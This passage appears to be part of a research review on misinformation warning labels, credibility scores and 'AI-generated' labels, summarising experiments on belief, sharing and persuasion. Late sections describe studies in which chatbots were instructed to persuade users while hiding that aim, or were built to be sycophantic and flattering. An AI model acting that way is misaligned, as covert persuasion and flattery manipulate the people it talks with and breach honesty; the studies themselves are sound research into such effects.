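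Questions about scepticism can be misleading. Puebla and colleagues measured "naïve skepticism", a habit of dismissing scientific or official information without weighing the evidence. People who scored high on it believed more of the false headlines, and those who dismissed science had slightly lower thresholds. In both of Hubeny and colleagues' studies, people who suspected secret plots also accepted more misinformation. If a platform asked users how much they distrust official sources and treated the most distrustful as sceptics, it might send reassuring messages to some of its most credulous users.

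Self-reports work better when they ask how a person handles information. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* describes a 15-item questionnaire whose scores correlate at .52 to .64 with tests of telling true claims from false. But if a platform used it to split users into a more and a less susceptible half, a test would put about three in ten of them in the other half. Another limitation is that the questionnaire measures susceptibility, which combines skill with readiness to believe.

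A platform could instead ask users to judge a set of true and false headlines and calculate d′ and c from the answers. The exact wording of the question seems to matter little. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of putting the question and three answer scales in 2,622 Americans. The number of headlines and their difficulty matter much more. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Using 80 items each time, Hubeny and colleagues obtained a reliability for the threshold of .91 with political headlines and .71 with vaccine statements. In the study by Puebla and colleagues, thresholds from the 16 odd-numbered and the 16 even-numbered headlines correlated at only .21.

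Suppose a platform divides users at the median into a trusting half and a sceptical half. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 10% of users would be in the wrong half with a reliability of .91, about 18% with .71 and about 35% with .21. With a reliability of .21, 43% of users would change halves between one set of 16 headlines and the next. In the earlier example with labels X and Y, perfect sorting added three points of discernment, but with 35% of users in the wrong half it would add only 0.9. Most of the misplaced users would score near the median, where the choice of label probably matters least, so a platform could reduce the damage by tailoring labels only for users with extreme scores.

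A reliable score from one sitting may still not describe a lasting trait. *Sensitivity to misinformation retractions in the continued influence paradigm* tested how people respond to corrections twice, four weeks apart, and reported evidence for stability, but this sensitivity is closer to a skill than to a threshold. Hubeny and colleagues suggest that thresholds may depend on the topic, which would explain why no trait predicted them in both studies. A user could then be trusting about politics and sceptical about vaccines, and a single persona would be wrong about her on one of those topics.

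### Watching what people do

A platform already has records of what its users open, share and report. These records cover months, so one unusual day has little influence on them, and users don't have to answer a questionnaire. But they record actions, and the threshold for acting differs from the threshold for believing. Gawronski and colleagues describe an experiment in which American partisans distinguished true from false political claims quite well when asked whether they were true. When asked what they would share, participants favoured true claims over false ones no more than chance would predict, and their thresholds were much higher. If real sharing follows the same pattern, a record of shares would make almost everyone look sceptical and unable to tell true claims from false ones.

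The share of true posts in a feed can also distort the measurement. A user with d′ = 1 and the ideal threshold of 0.5 would believe 65% of the posts in a feed where 90% are true, and 42% in a feed where 30% are true. Her disposition is the same in both, but a system that counted only how often she accepted posts would class her as more sceptical in the second. To correct for this, the platform would need to know which posts were true, but fact-checkers examine only a small fraction of them.

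### Inferring disposition from other data

Kaufman and colleagues propose a less direct method, in which a platform would infer a user's personality from their social media behaviour and choose the warning accordingly. They did not try this themselves, but they cite research that has detected personality this way. Privacy law may restrict such inferences.

Errors accumulate over the two steps. Suppose the platform's estimate of a trait correlates at .40 with the real trait, and the trait correlates at .40 with the user's threshold. If the trait is the only link between them, the estimate correlates with the threshold at just .16, and the platform would put about 45% of users in the wrong half, compared with 50% by chance. The .40 for the second step is itself optimistic, because the strongest link between any trait and the threshold in Hubeny and colleagues' first study was .23, and it disappeared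 in the second.

News habits give some information about a user's disposition, though more about skill than general trust. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) uses a 2022 survey on claims for and against Russia, with 19,037 respondents in 19 European and American countries. People who relied on newspapers were better at telling true claims from false ones, while those who got news through messaging apps were worse at it and more biased. Social media use had no link with this ability. These are average differences between large groups, so a platform that classified individuals by them would misjudge many careful readers who get their news from group chats.

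## How uniform warnings and credibility scores affect different users

Even a perfect measure of disposition would help a platform only if people with different dispositions did better with different labels. The usual reason to expect this is that people who distrust a warning's source may ignore the warning, or even believe the post more because of it. Fact-checkers' warnings are a good test case because platforms have shown the same ones to everyone, including the many people who distrust fact-checkers.

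### Readers who distrust fact-checkers

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, first surveyed 1,000 people on how much they trusted professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), Republicans who knew more about news and scored higher on analytic thinking were even more distrustful relative to Democrats, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the distrust.

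Martel and Rand then combined data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 Americans. Participants judged how accurate headlines were in ten experiments and said whether they would share them in the other eleven. Each participant saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings.

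| Change in response to labelled false headlines | All participants | Those who distrust fact-checkers most |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | −27.6% | −12.9% |
| Willingness to share | −24.7% | −16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If people without warnings believed 40 of every 100 false headlines, the average reduction would bring that down to 29, and the reduction among the most distrustful would bring it down to 35. The warnings lost about half of their effect on belief in this group and about a third of their effect on sharing, but they still helped. The difference for sharing may not be real, because Martel's earlier analysis of the experiments, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, found that trust changed the effect on belief but found no evidence that it changed the effect on sharing.

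There are several possible reasons why people respond to warnings from sources they distrust. Martel and Rand suggest that they might accept a verdict on one headline while remaining suspicious of fact-checkers in general, or might trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. A warning could also prompt them to look for other signs that a headline is false, or make them worry about their reputation if they share it. Finally, some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to express support for their party. In that case, a platform that sorted users with a questionnaire would be sorting them partly by party loyalty, and would misjudge how they respond to labels.

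The questionnaire predicted which participants would choose to see warnings. This is a problem for user-chosen indicators, because the people most likely to turn warnings off would lose a benefit they don't expect to get.

The experiments measured sharing intentions, which can differ from behaviour on a live platform. In its review of earlier research, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found Twitter's warning labels made no overall difference to how people interacted with posts, although labels with context or a good explanation could reduce interaction.

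### A smaller effect and a reversed effect

Whether a platform should show a warning to everyone depends on whether the warning's effect differs between users only in size or also in sign. Suppose a warning lowers belief in false posts by 12 percentage points among trusting users and by 5 points among distrustful ones. The platform should show it to both groups, because hiding it from the distrustful users would leave them believing more falsehoods. If the warning instead raised belief in false posts by 5 points among distrustful users, the platform should hide it from them. Statisticians call a difference in size a quantitative interaction and a difference in sign a qualitative one.

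Martel and Rand found that the effect of fact-checkers' warnings varied between users in size but not in direction. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that these warnings backfire among people who distrust fact-checkers, a worry the researchers consider overstated. But the experiments compared a warning with no warning, so they don't show whether a different label would work better for those people.

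As with the imaginary labels X and Y earlier, the answer to that question depends on whether the difference between two labels changes sign from one group to the other.

### Changing who issues the warning

A platform could tailor a warning label simply by keeping its verdict on a post but changing the source it names for that verdict. Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, tested whether the source matters to people of different politics. They built a website that resembled Twitter and showed 1,677 liberal and conservative Americans six true and six false posts about COVID-19. Each participant saw posts from invented candidates for Congress who were either all liberal or all conservative. The false posts carried either no label or a label saying that an algorithm, other users or fact-checkers disputed their accuracy.

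The table shows how much each label lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts on a seven-point scale.

| Reader and post | Algorithm | Fact-checkers | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative reader, conservative post | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Conservative reader, liberal post | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Liberal reader, conservative post | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Liberal reader, liberal post | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

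No label raised belief in any of the four cases. The clearest difference between parties was for warnings from other users, which had no detectable effect on conservatives reading conservative posts, while the algorithm's warning worked significantly better in that case. Relying only on warnings from other users would therefore be a problem for those readers, but a platform could solve it by changing the label for everyone.

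Tailoring labels by party would add very little. If the four cases were equally common, showing everyone the algorithm's label would lower perceived accuracy by an average of 0.57 points. Showing conservatives the algorithm's label and liberals the fact-checkers' label would lower it by 0.60. Even this gain is doubtful, since Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labels in any of the four cases.

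*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) examined trust in news as well as politics. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each rated eight posts on various topics, half of them false. The false posts had either no warning or a warning from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. The AI tool's warning had the largest effect, but its advantage over the others was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

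Trust in news organisations changed which warnings worked, but political leaning did not reliably do so. Among people with low trust in news, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the warning from fact-checkers and 0.20 for the warning from other users. The platform's own warning had no significant effect on this group. Among people with higher trust in news, all four warnings worked, and the AI warning was no better than the rest.

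Horne also fitted a straight line for each warning to show how its effect changes with trust in news, which he scored from −6 (strong distrust) to +6 (strong trust). The table gives the reductions in a person's total trust in the four false posts, as implied by those lines. Total trust is scored from −4 to +4.

| Trust in news | AI tool | Fact-checkers | Other users | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
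| −4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| +4 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

These results come closer to supporting tailored warnings, because the AI warning is best for people who distrust news, while the platform's and the fact-checkers' warnings appear better for people who trust it a lot. Few participants trusted news that much, though, so the bottom row is uncertain and the possible gain from tailoring is small. If trust in news follows a normal distribution with the average and spread that Horne reports, showing everyone the AI warning would lower trust in false posts by about 0.59 points. Giving each person the best warning for their level of trust in news, with no sorting errors, would lower it by about 0.61.

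A platform also has to be honest about a label's source. It can't attribute a fact-checker's verdict to an AI tool, even if some readers would find that more persuasive. It could choose which source to emphasise only if several had checked the post.

Studies also disagree about which warning sources work best. Horne cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' warnings discouraged people from sharing false headlines the most and AI warnings the least. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) points out that such disagreements arise partly because researchers measure different things. In Horne's study, trust in a post and willingness to share it correlated at only .3. Opinions of AI may also have changed since these experiments.

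People's opinions of labels are a poor guide to how they respond to them. infoDOCKET's *New Article* summarises a survey in which Republicans rated every type of fact-checking label less effective than Democrats did. In the study by Jia and colleagues, conservatives also thought less of the labels than liberals did, yet the algorithm's and the fact-checkers' labels lowered conservatives' belief in false posts from either political side.

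A platform could also look for a single message that people on both sides accept. Twitter tried this with Birdwatch, where users write and rate notes on misleading posts, and an algorithm selects notes that appeal to people with different views. In a pilot study for *Birdwatch* (2022), the notes' effect on readers varied more by ideology or party than by age, gender or race. Even so, readers were much less divided over the selected notes than Americans are over whether platforms should label misleading content.

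### Credibility scores from an AI system

Credibility scores can be favourable or unfavourable, so they can raise or lower belief in a post. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines, and their own willingness to share them, from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines. Another saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. A third saw political-bias labels from GroundNews, a news comparison service, and a fourth saw the same labels reversed.

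The GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy when a headline suited the reader's politics, but readers discounted them when it didn't. The labels also had less effect on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's assessments had a similar average effect across political groups and raised perceived accuracy whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics. Hoq and colleagues conclude that AI feedback can moderate partisan bias.

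The paper's title overstates its results. On average, GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did, and ChatGPT came first only for willingness to share. Politics also affected how people used ChatGPT's verdicts. For example, participants were nearly twice as willing to share a headline rated "somewhat accurate" if it suited their own side. Both liberals and conservatives gave their highest accuracy ratings to headlines from the political centre, so there was no simple partisan bias to correct.

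The two labels also differed in content, not just source. ChatGPT judged whether a headline was accurate, while GroundNews described political bias, and a bias label gives readers an obvious reason to think about politics. To test whether readers prefer an AI system as such, researchers would have to attach the same verdict to both names, as Jia and colleagues did with their labels.

A label's effect may reverse direction for some users. GroundNews labels made conservatives less willing to share headlines than those who saw no label, which Hoq and colleagues call "counterproductive". But this effect is harmful only if the headlines were accurate. They measured how accurate people thought the headlines were, not how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones. An AI score that influences all political groups equally is useful if it is right, but harms them all equally if it is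 wrong.

### Ofcom's trial of labels and training

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, compared several interventions in the trial behind *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026). In a simulated feed, 6,000 adults in the United Kingdom judged ten true posts and five false ones and said how confident they were.

Some participants first took a short quiz that taught them to spot false content, and some of those also got a reminder halfway through the feed. On the false posts, participants saw either no label or one of three: a statement that independent fact-checkers had flagged the information as fake, a statement that AI had flagged it as fake, or a note from other users explaining what might be wrong. The AI verification label was a warning label because it concerned whether the post was true, not whether AI had made it.

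Ofcom calls the trial "adaptive" because of how it assigned participants to the twelve arms, a control group and eleven interventions. In the first round, Ofcom divided 1,050 people equally among the arms. In the next three rounds, an algorithm sent more participants to the arms that had done well so far, while keeping at least a 2% chance of assignment to every arm. In the fifth round, Ofcom compared only the best intervention with the control group. The algorithm did not take into account whether a new participant was trusting or sceptical, and no label changed in response to the person reading it, so the trial did not test an adaptive indicator.

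The table covers some of the arms in the first four rounds. As before, discernment is the share of true posts believed minus the share of false posts believed.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.2% | 18.0% | 50.2 points |
| Users' note | 69.2% | 17.2% | 52.0 points |
| Fact-checker label | 68.5% | 11.1% | 57.4 points |
| AI verification label | 66.8% | 7.7% | 59.1 points |
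| Quiz | 67.7% | 6.5% | 61.2 points |
| Quiz, reminder and fact-checker label | 66.3% | 4.3% | 62.0 points |
| Quiz and AI verification label | 68.1% | 5.4% | 62.7 points |

The quiz did slightly better than any label alone, even though the labels marked every false post and the quiz gave no verdict on the posts. This makes training an alternative to tailored labels, at least in the short term. The small differences between the better-performing arms are unreliable, partly because the algorithm assigned few people to some of them. Ofcom's analysis includes 980 people who got the quiz, reminder and fact-checker label, but only 136 who got the AI verification label alone.

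Ofcom chose the combination of quiz, reminder and fact-checker label for the fifth round because it had the highest average on a score that combined correctness with confidence. A correct answer with 80% confidence scored 80, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scored 20. In the final round, the combination raised this score from 65.5 to 70.4, entirely through higher scores on false posts.

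The trial is fairly reassuring about general scepticism, because no intervention significantly reduced belief in true posts overall. The general measures that Hoes and colleagues tested did reduce it. In the final round, however, the combination may have had a small effect of this kind. It lowered the share of true posts that people believed by 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and significantly lowered scores on some individual true posts. Ofcom says that training may work partly by making people less trusting of everything.

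The combination prevented about 12 errors for every 100 false posts. If the 1.5-point drop is real, the combination also caused 1.5 errors for every 100 true posts. It would then cause more errors than it prevented in any feed with more than about eight true posts for every false one. Ofcom's own feed had two true posts for every false one.

The published results are averages over all participants. Ofcom asked people about their politics and their attitudes to social media but does not report whether the most effective intervention differed between people. Labels may also be less effective elsewhere. An experiment with social media users in Kenya and Nigeria found no detectable effect of warning flags on sharing.

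### False posts without a label

Fact-checkers examine only a small share of the false posts on a real platform. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can make the remaining false posts more believable. When people see warnings on some stories, they may assume that stories without one have passed a check. AI labels might also cause this form of spillover.

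In *The implied truth effect*, 1Cademy's notes on the first experiment put the increase in belief in unlabelled false posts at almost a third of the warning's own effect, which could be enough to cancel out the benefit of the warnings. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false post by 12 percentage points, and seeing warnings elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled false post by 4. In a feed with 100 false posts, labelling 40 would lower average belief by 2.4 points, labelling 25 would leave it unchanged, and labelling only 10 would raise it by 2.4 points. Sparse labelling could do less harm than this, because people who rarely see a warning may not draw any conclusion when one is missing.

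Participants in Martel and Rand's experiments saw warnings on most of the false headlines. The results therefore show how people respond to a labelled post, but may overstate the overall benefit of labels in a feed where most false posts have none.

The implied truth effect could also differ between users. A person who trusts fact-checkers has more reason to take a missing label as a sign that a post is true than a person who thinks fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly. The people who benefit most from warnings could then also be the most misled when warnings are missing. If so, comparing only responses to labelled posts would overstate how much more trusting users benefit from warnings than distrustful users do.

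A uniform design can reduce the problem. Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments with 6,739 Americans, and MIT News reports that adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the effect. This agrees with the earlier signal-detection example, in which marking both true and false posts helped the trusting user and the sceptic equally. However, confirming so many true stories remains difficult.

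### When the warning is wrong

Nearly all of these experiments used warnings that were always correct. Real fact-checkers and detection systems make mistakes, and people often accept those mistakes. In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023), participants saw verdicts from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They agreed with it in 79% of cases when it was right and in 58% when it was wrong. They therefore judged about 68% of the stories correctly, on average no better than the algorithm. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites Hameleers and Marquart's finding that malicious misinformation labels can also make authentic content less credible.

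Errors can also weaken correct warnings. In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) showed 1,004 Americans nine false and nine accurate posts in a simulated version of TikTok, Telegram or X. Some participants saw fact-checks, community notes or a panel listing the post's suspicious features. Others had to answer a question about the post's accuracy before moving on, or watched a video about manipulation techniques at the start.

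For every intervention except the video, the researchers made one version that was always right and one with errors. The version with errors missed three of the nine false posts and wrongly flagged two of the nine accurate ones, so six of its eight warnings were correct.

When the interventions were always right, the fact-checks and panels significantly lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts, and community notes had a weaker effect. None of the interventions significantly reduced willingness to share false posts. The versions with errors had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, and Hartwig said in an interview for ATHENE's *New study* (2026) that the positive effect "disappeared completely". Participants also found the versions with errors less helpful and more annoying.

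Part of this loss would happen even if people trusted the warnings as much as before. Warnings can't directly lower belief in false posts that don't carry them, so leaving them off a third of the false posts would reduce their average effect across all nine false posts by about a third. The rest of the effect would disappear only if people also reacted in some other way, such as by distrusting the warnings or believing the unlabeled false posts more. But the study had only about 100 people in each condition across the three platforms, so it could have missed a reduced effect that was still useful.

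Hartwig and colleagues used a higher error rate than recent detection systems have so that people would notice mistakes within 18 posts, and they expect professional fact-checkers to make far fewer mistakes. Their result still matters for the choice between uniform and tailored warnings. In the studies by Jia and colleagues and by Horne, matching labels to readers as well as possible would have increased the effect of a good uniform warning by only about 5%. Missing a third of the false posts would reduce a warning's effect by far more than that, and a tailored warning would miss the same posts.

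## What an "AI-generated" label does to belief and persuasion

An AI label can change what people believe even though, unlike a fact-checker's warning, it gives no verdict on a post. How it does this matters for tailoring labels to readers, because only some explanations predict that all readers will shift their beliefs in the same direction.

### From origin to belief

In the simplest case, readers treat the label as a fact about where the item came from. Suppose a reader of the flood story thinks a flood 70% likely from the text alone, and 95% likely after also seeing what looks like a photograph of the submerged bridge. When she learns from a label that AI made the picture, she should return to 70%, because the picture is now evidence neither for nor against the flood. Origin matters less for a written argument, because readers can judge its reasons and figures whoever wrote it.

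She might instead take the label as a warning that something is wrong with the post. Her estimate could then fall to 40%, lower than the text alone would justify. If most people read AI labels this way, the labels will reduce belief in both true and false items.

The label can also remind readers of what they already think of AI. Some people trust a computer's output less than a person's, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Others assume that machines are objective, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic, and may believe the post more. This explanation supports tailoring labels the most, because the same label could raise belief in one group and lower it in another.

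### Headlines and news articles

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) first showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Participants rated either each headline's accuracy or their willingness to share it. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the label "False".

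People therefore did not treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false". But the label lowered their ratings of true headlines as well as false ones, and of human-written headlines as well as ChatGPT's. This is mild general scepticism, like the effect of the imaginary Label B. ChatGPT's writing can't explain the lower ratings, because participants who saw no labels rated its headlines as slightly more accurate than the human versions.

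A second experiment, with about 3,000 people, tested what readers thought the label meant. Some participants saw no definition, while others were told that AI had only improved the text's style, that it had written a first draft, or that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The labels reduced ratings only when people saw the last definition or none. Readers apparently assume that a label without a definition means AI did everything. A platform could correct that mistake by showing everyone a more precise label.

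Precise wording seems to help in other studies too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Merle, Krueger and Schneider in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But longer explanations don't always reassure readers. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a detailed account. Only the detailed account lowered trust and subscriptions, but both disclosures led people to check sources more often. With so few participants, the study is weak evidence that the single line is harmless.

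*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) is based on a random sample of 3,861 people in Britain, so its results represent the public better than those from volunteer panels. Participants read an article in the style of BBC News about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

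The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in basic income, the policy the article discussed, fell by about 3% of its range. Neither support for the policy nor concern about misinformation in general changed significantly.

Before reading, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw a short introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism. Wang and colleagues expected the introduction to strengthen the label's effect, but it weakened it. Judging from the reported figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not seen the introduction and by only 0.08 among those who had. In mid-2024, when the experiment took place, many participants had heard little about generative AI, and part of the label's effect may have come from surprise. If so, the effect may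 be smaller now that AI is far more familiar.

Several reviews have found that AI labels reduce the credibility of news only slightly on average. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that people rated news with an AI label as slightly less credible than news with a human label. The difference was larger when a person had actually written the text, so experiments that put an AI label on human writing may exaggerate the effect of an accurate label. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small loss of credibility across 30 experiments.

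*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) reviewed 47 studies and found that most of the results on credibility showed no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. These findings are compatible with a small overall effect, because small experiments often miss small effects. If an AI label lowered credibility by 0.15 standard deviations, a study with 200 people in each group would detect it only about one time in three. Most individual results would then be null, even though the combined data showed a real effect.

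### Process labels and harm labels on pictures

For pictures, the most detailed evidence comes from Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels about how an image was made with labels about its potential harm. In their first experiment, in October 2023, 3,223 Americans each saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image and either no label or one of four labels. "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the one between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not.

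These labels differed in several ways at once, so in the second experiment the researchers built each label from separate parts. A label could state that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence", that it was "edited or digitally altered", or neither. It could also warn that the image "could mislead people". The table shows how much each combination lowered belief in the claim and the credibility of the image, in standard deviations. The figures for labels with a single part are approximate because they are calculated from the reported average effects and interactions.

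| Label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Altered | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Could mislead | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Altered and could mislead | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The process labels affected the picture's credibility more than the claim's, as one would expect if people read them partly as information about where the picture came from. The harm label affected both about equally. The "altered" label didn't mention AI, yet it lowered the pictures' credibility as much as labels that did, so dislike of AI can't be the main reason people doubted the pictures.

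People also seem to have read the process labels as warnings. Participants rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "could mislead people" for judging whether the content was true, although only the harm label said that the content could deceive. This overlap may explain why the combined labels had less effect than their parts added together. The "AI-generated and could mislead" label lowered belief by 0.34, but it would have lowered belief by about 0.44 if its two parts had worked independently.

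A platform that wants to reduce belief in AI-made falsehoods therefore has a good uniform option in the combined label. On the accurate flood story, however, the harm part would be wrong, and even the process part could do damage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated illustrations but also made people more sceptical of true claims with such illustrations. (Participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, a form of spillover.)

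The reason given for using AI can affect how readers respond. In research by Li and Lu, people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when told that the images protected someone's privacy than when told that they saved money or when shown only a plain disclaimer. But even with a good reason, people trusted the news organisation less when it used AI-generated images than when it used photographs. For the flood story, a label might explain that the newspaper had no photograph and used AI to illustrate its report.

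Doubts about a picture can also affect attitudes. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (2026) reports that realistic AI-made pictures of disasters reduced support for climate action when people suspected their origin. In its third experiment, 1,494 Americans read an appeal by itself, with such a picture, or with the same picture and an AI label. The appeal by itself is the baseline. If support is lower with the labelled picture, the picture has weakened the appeal as well as losing its value as evidence, perhaps because readers felt that the campaign was trying to manipulate them.

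People who suspect a picture is AI-generated may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the effect of suspicion is harder to interpret than that of a randomly assigned label. Still, the result is a reason to think that doubts about an image's origin may sometimes affect attitudes, especially when a campaign relies on the image for emotional force.

### Written arguments and conversations

Written arguments seem to persuade people about as well with an AI label as without one. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short message by GPT-4o in July 2024. Each message was about one of four policy questions: geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. The researchers chose topics not very polarised, so that people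 would be open to persuasion, and corrected factual errors in the messages.

Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others that it came from a human policy expert, and others saw no author label. They rated their agreement with the policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Agreement rose by 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The label also had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

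Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so few had overlooked or rejected the label. Among those who saw no label, only 31% thought the author was an AI system, while 39% thought it was a person and the rest were unsure. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but it did not make the argument much less persuasive.

The experiment can't exclude a small effect. Within its margin of error, the label could have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points, almost a fifth of the total. If people who trusted a message slightly less were also slightly less persuaded by it, say by a tenth, the loss would be only about 0.9 points, probably too small to detect. The study therefore contradicts the small losses of credibility in other experiments less sharply than its title suggests.

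The label's flattering wording, "expert AI model," may also have helped. The messages cited data and named authorities, so readers had reasons to agree that did not depend on the author. A label might matter more on an emotional appeal or a personal story. Gallegos and colleagues also recruited from an online panel whose members tend to be familiar with AI. The effect they found on perceived accuracy is statistically compatible with the effect Wang and colleagues found among participants who had read about AI first, but smaller than the effect among those who had not.

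*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more recent system in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw the same label along with these instructions, including the position the chatbot would argue for.

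| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

In this case, the AI label could have informed almost no one, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI system. The instructions did contain new information, and people who saw them were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

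This resembles the difference between process and harm labels on pictures. For a chatbot, the useful information is its aim, which a platform or campaign could disclose to everyone. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim may have put people off more than learning which position it would argue for.

A warning about a chatbot's conduct does not always weaken its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real problem in their relationships. The chatbot was designed to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. A basic AI label made no detectable difference to how people saw the chatbot. Stronger warnings that disclosed the sycophancy made people rate it as less objective but had little effect on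 how far they accepted its advice. One possible reason this result differs from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's is that people enjoy being told they are right in a quarrel, even by a source they know to be biased. Another is that the warnings didn't quote specific instructions.

AI labels also leave useful persuasion largely intact. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot with an AI label became 7.1 percentage points less confident in a conspiracy theory they had believed, while confidence in the control group rose by 0.8 points. The study attributes the improvement to the conversation, "despite" people seeing the chatbot as AI. Labelling chatbots would therefore do little to protect people from manipulation, but a platform that used a chatbot to correct false beliefs could disclose that it was AI with little loss of effect.

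### False science posts that became more credible

In the studies so far, the labels have lowered credibility slightly or left it unchanged. Lin and Zhang (2026) found a more worrying result in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were about food safety and four were about preventing disease, and two on each topic were false. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red label that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI."

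The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71. People rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones without labels, but 0.09 points lower with them. The label therefore eliminated their discernment, which is worse than making them more sceptical of all posts.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label prompted people to see the posts as objective and machine-like. This could make a confidently stated falsehood seem factual, while true posts lost some of the authority people associate with human experts. They also suggest that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the countries where most earlier studies took place. The experiment did not test either explanation. A preference for machine objectivity should normally help true posts too, so the first explanation requires the same label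 to have two opposite effects.

Another reason for caution is that the study used only four false posts, two about food and two about disease, and the increase came mainly from the food posts. For a person with an average attitude to AI, the label raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points. The overall average implies an increase of only about 0.4 points for false disease posts. Something about the food posts may have made an AI label unusually reassuring.

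Other research also makes such a large increase surprising. A meta-analysis described in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) combined 60 effects from experiments on AI-generated misinformation. On average, labels modestly reduced the credibility of misinformation, but their effects varied widely with the medium, design and context. Lin and Zhang's result is not a good estimate of how AI labels affect false posts in general, but it could be a real exception, and a platform in China would have good reason to try to replicate it before relying on a similar label.

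### Readers who might react in the opposite direction

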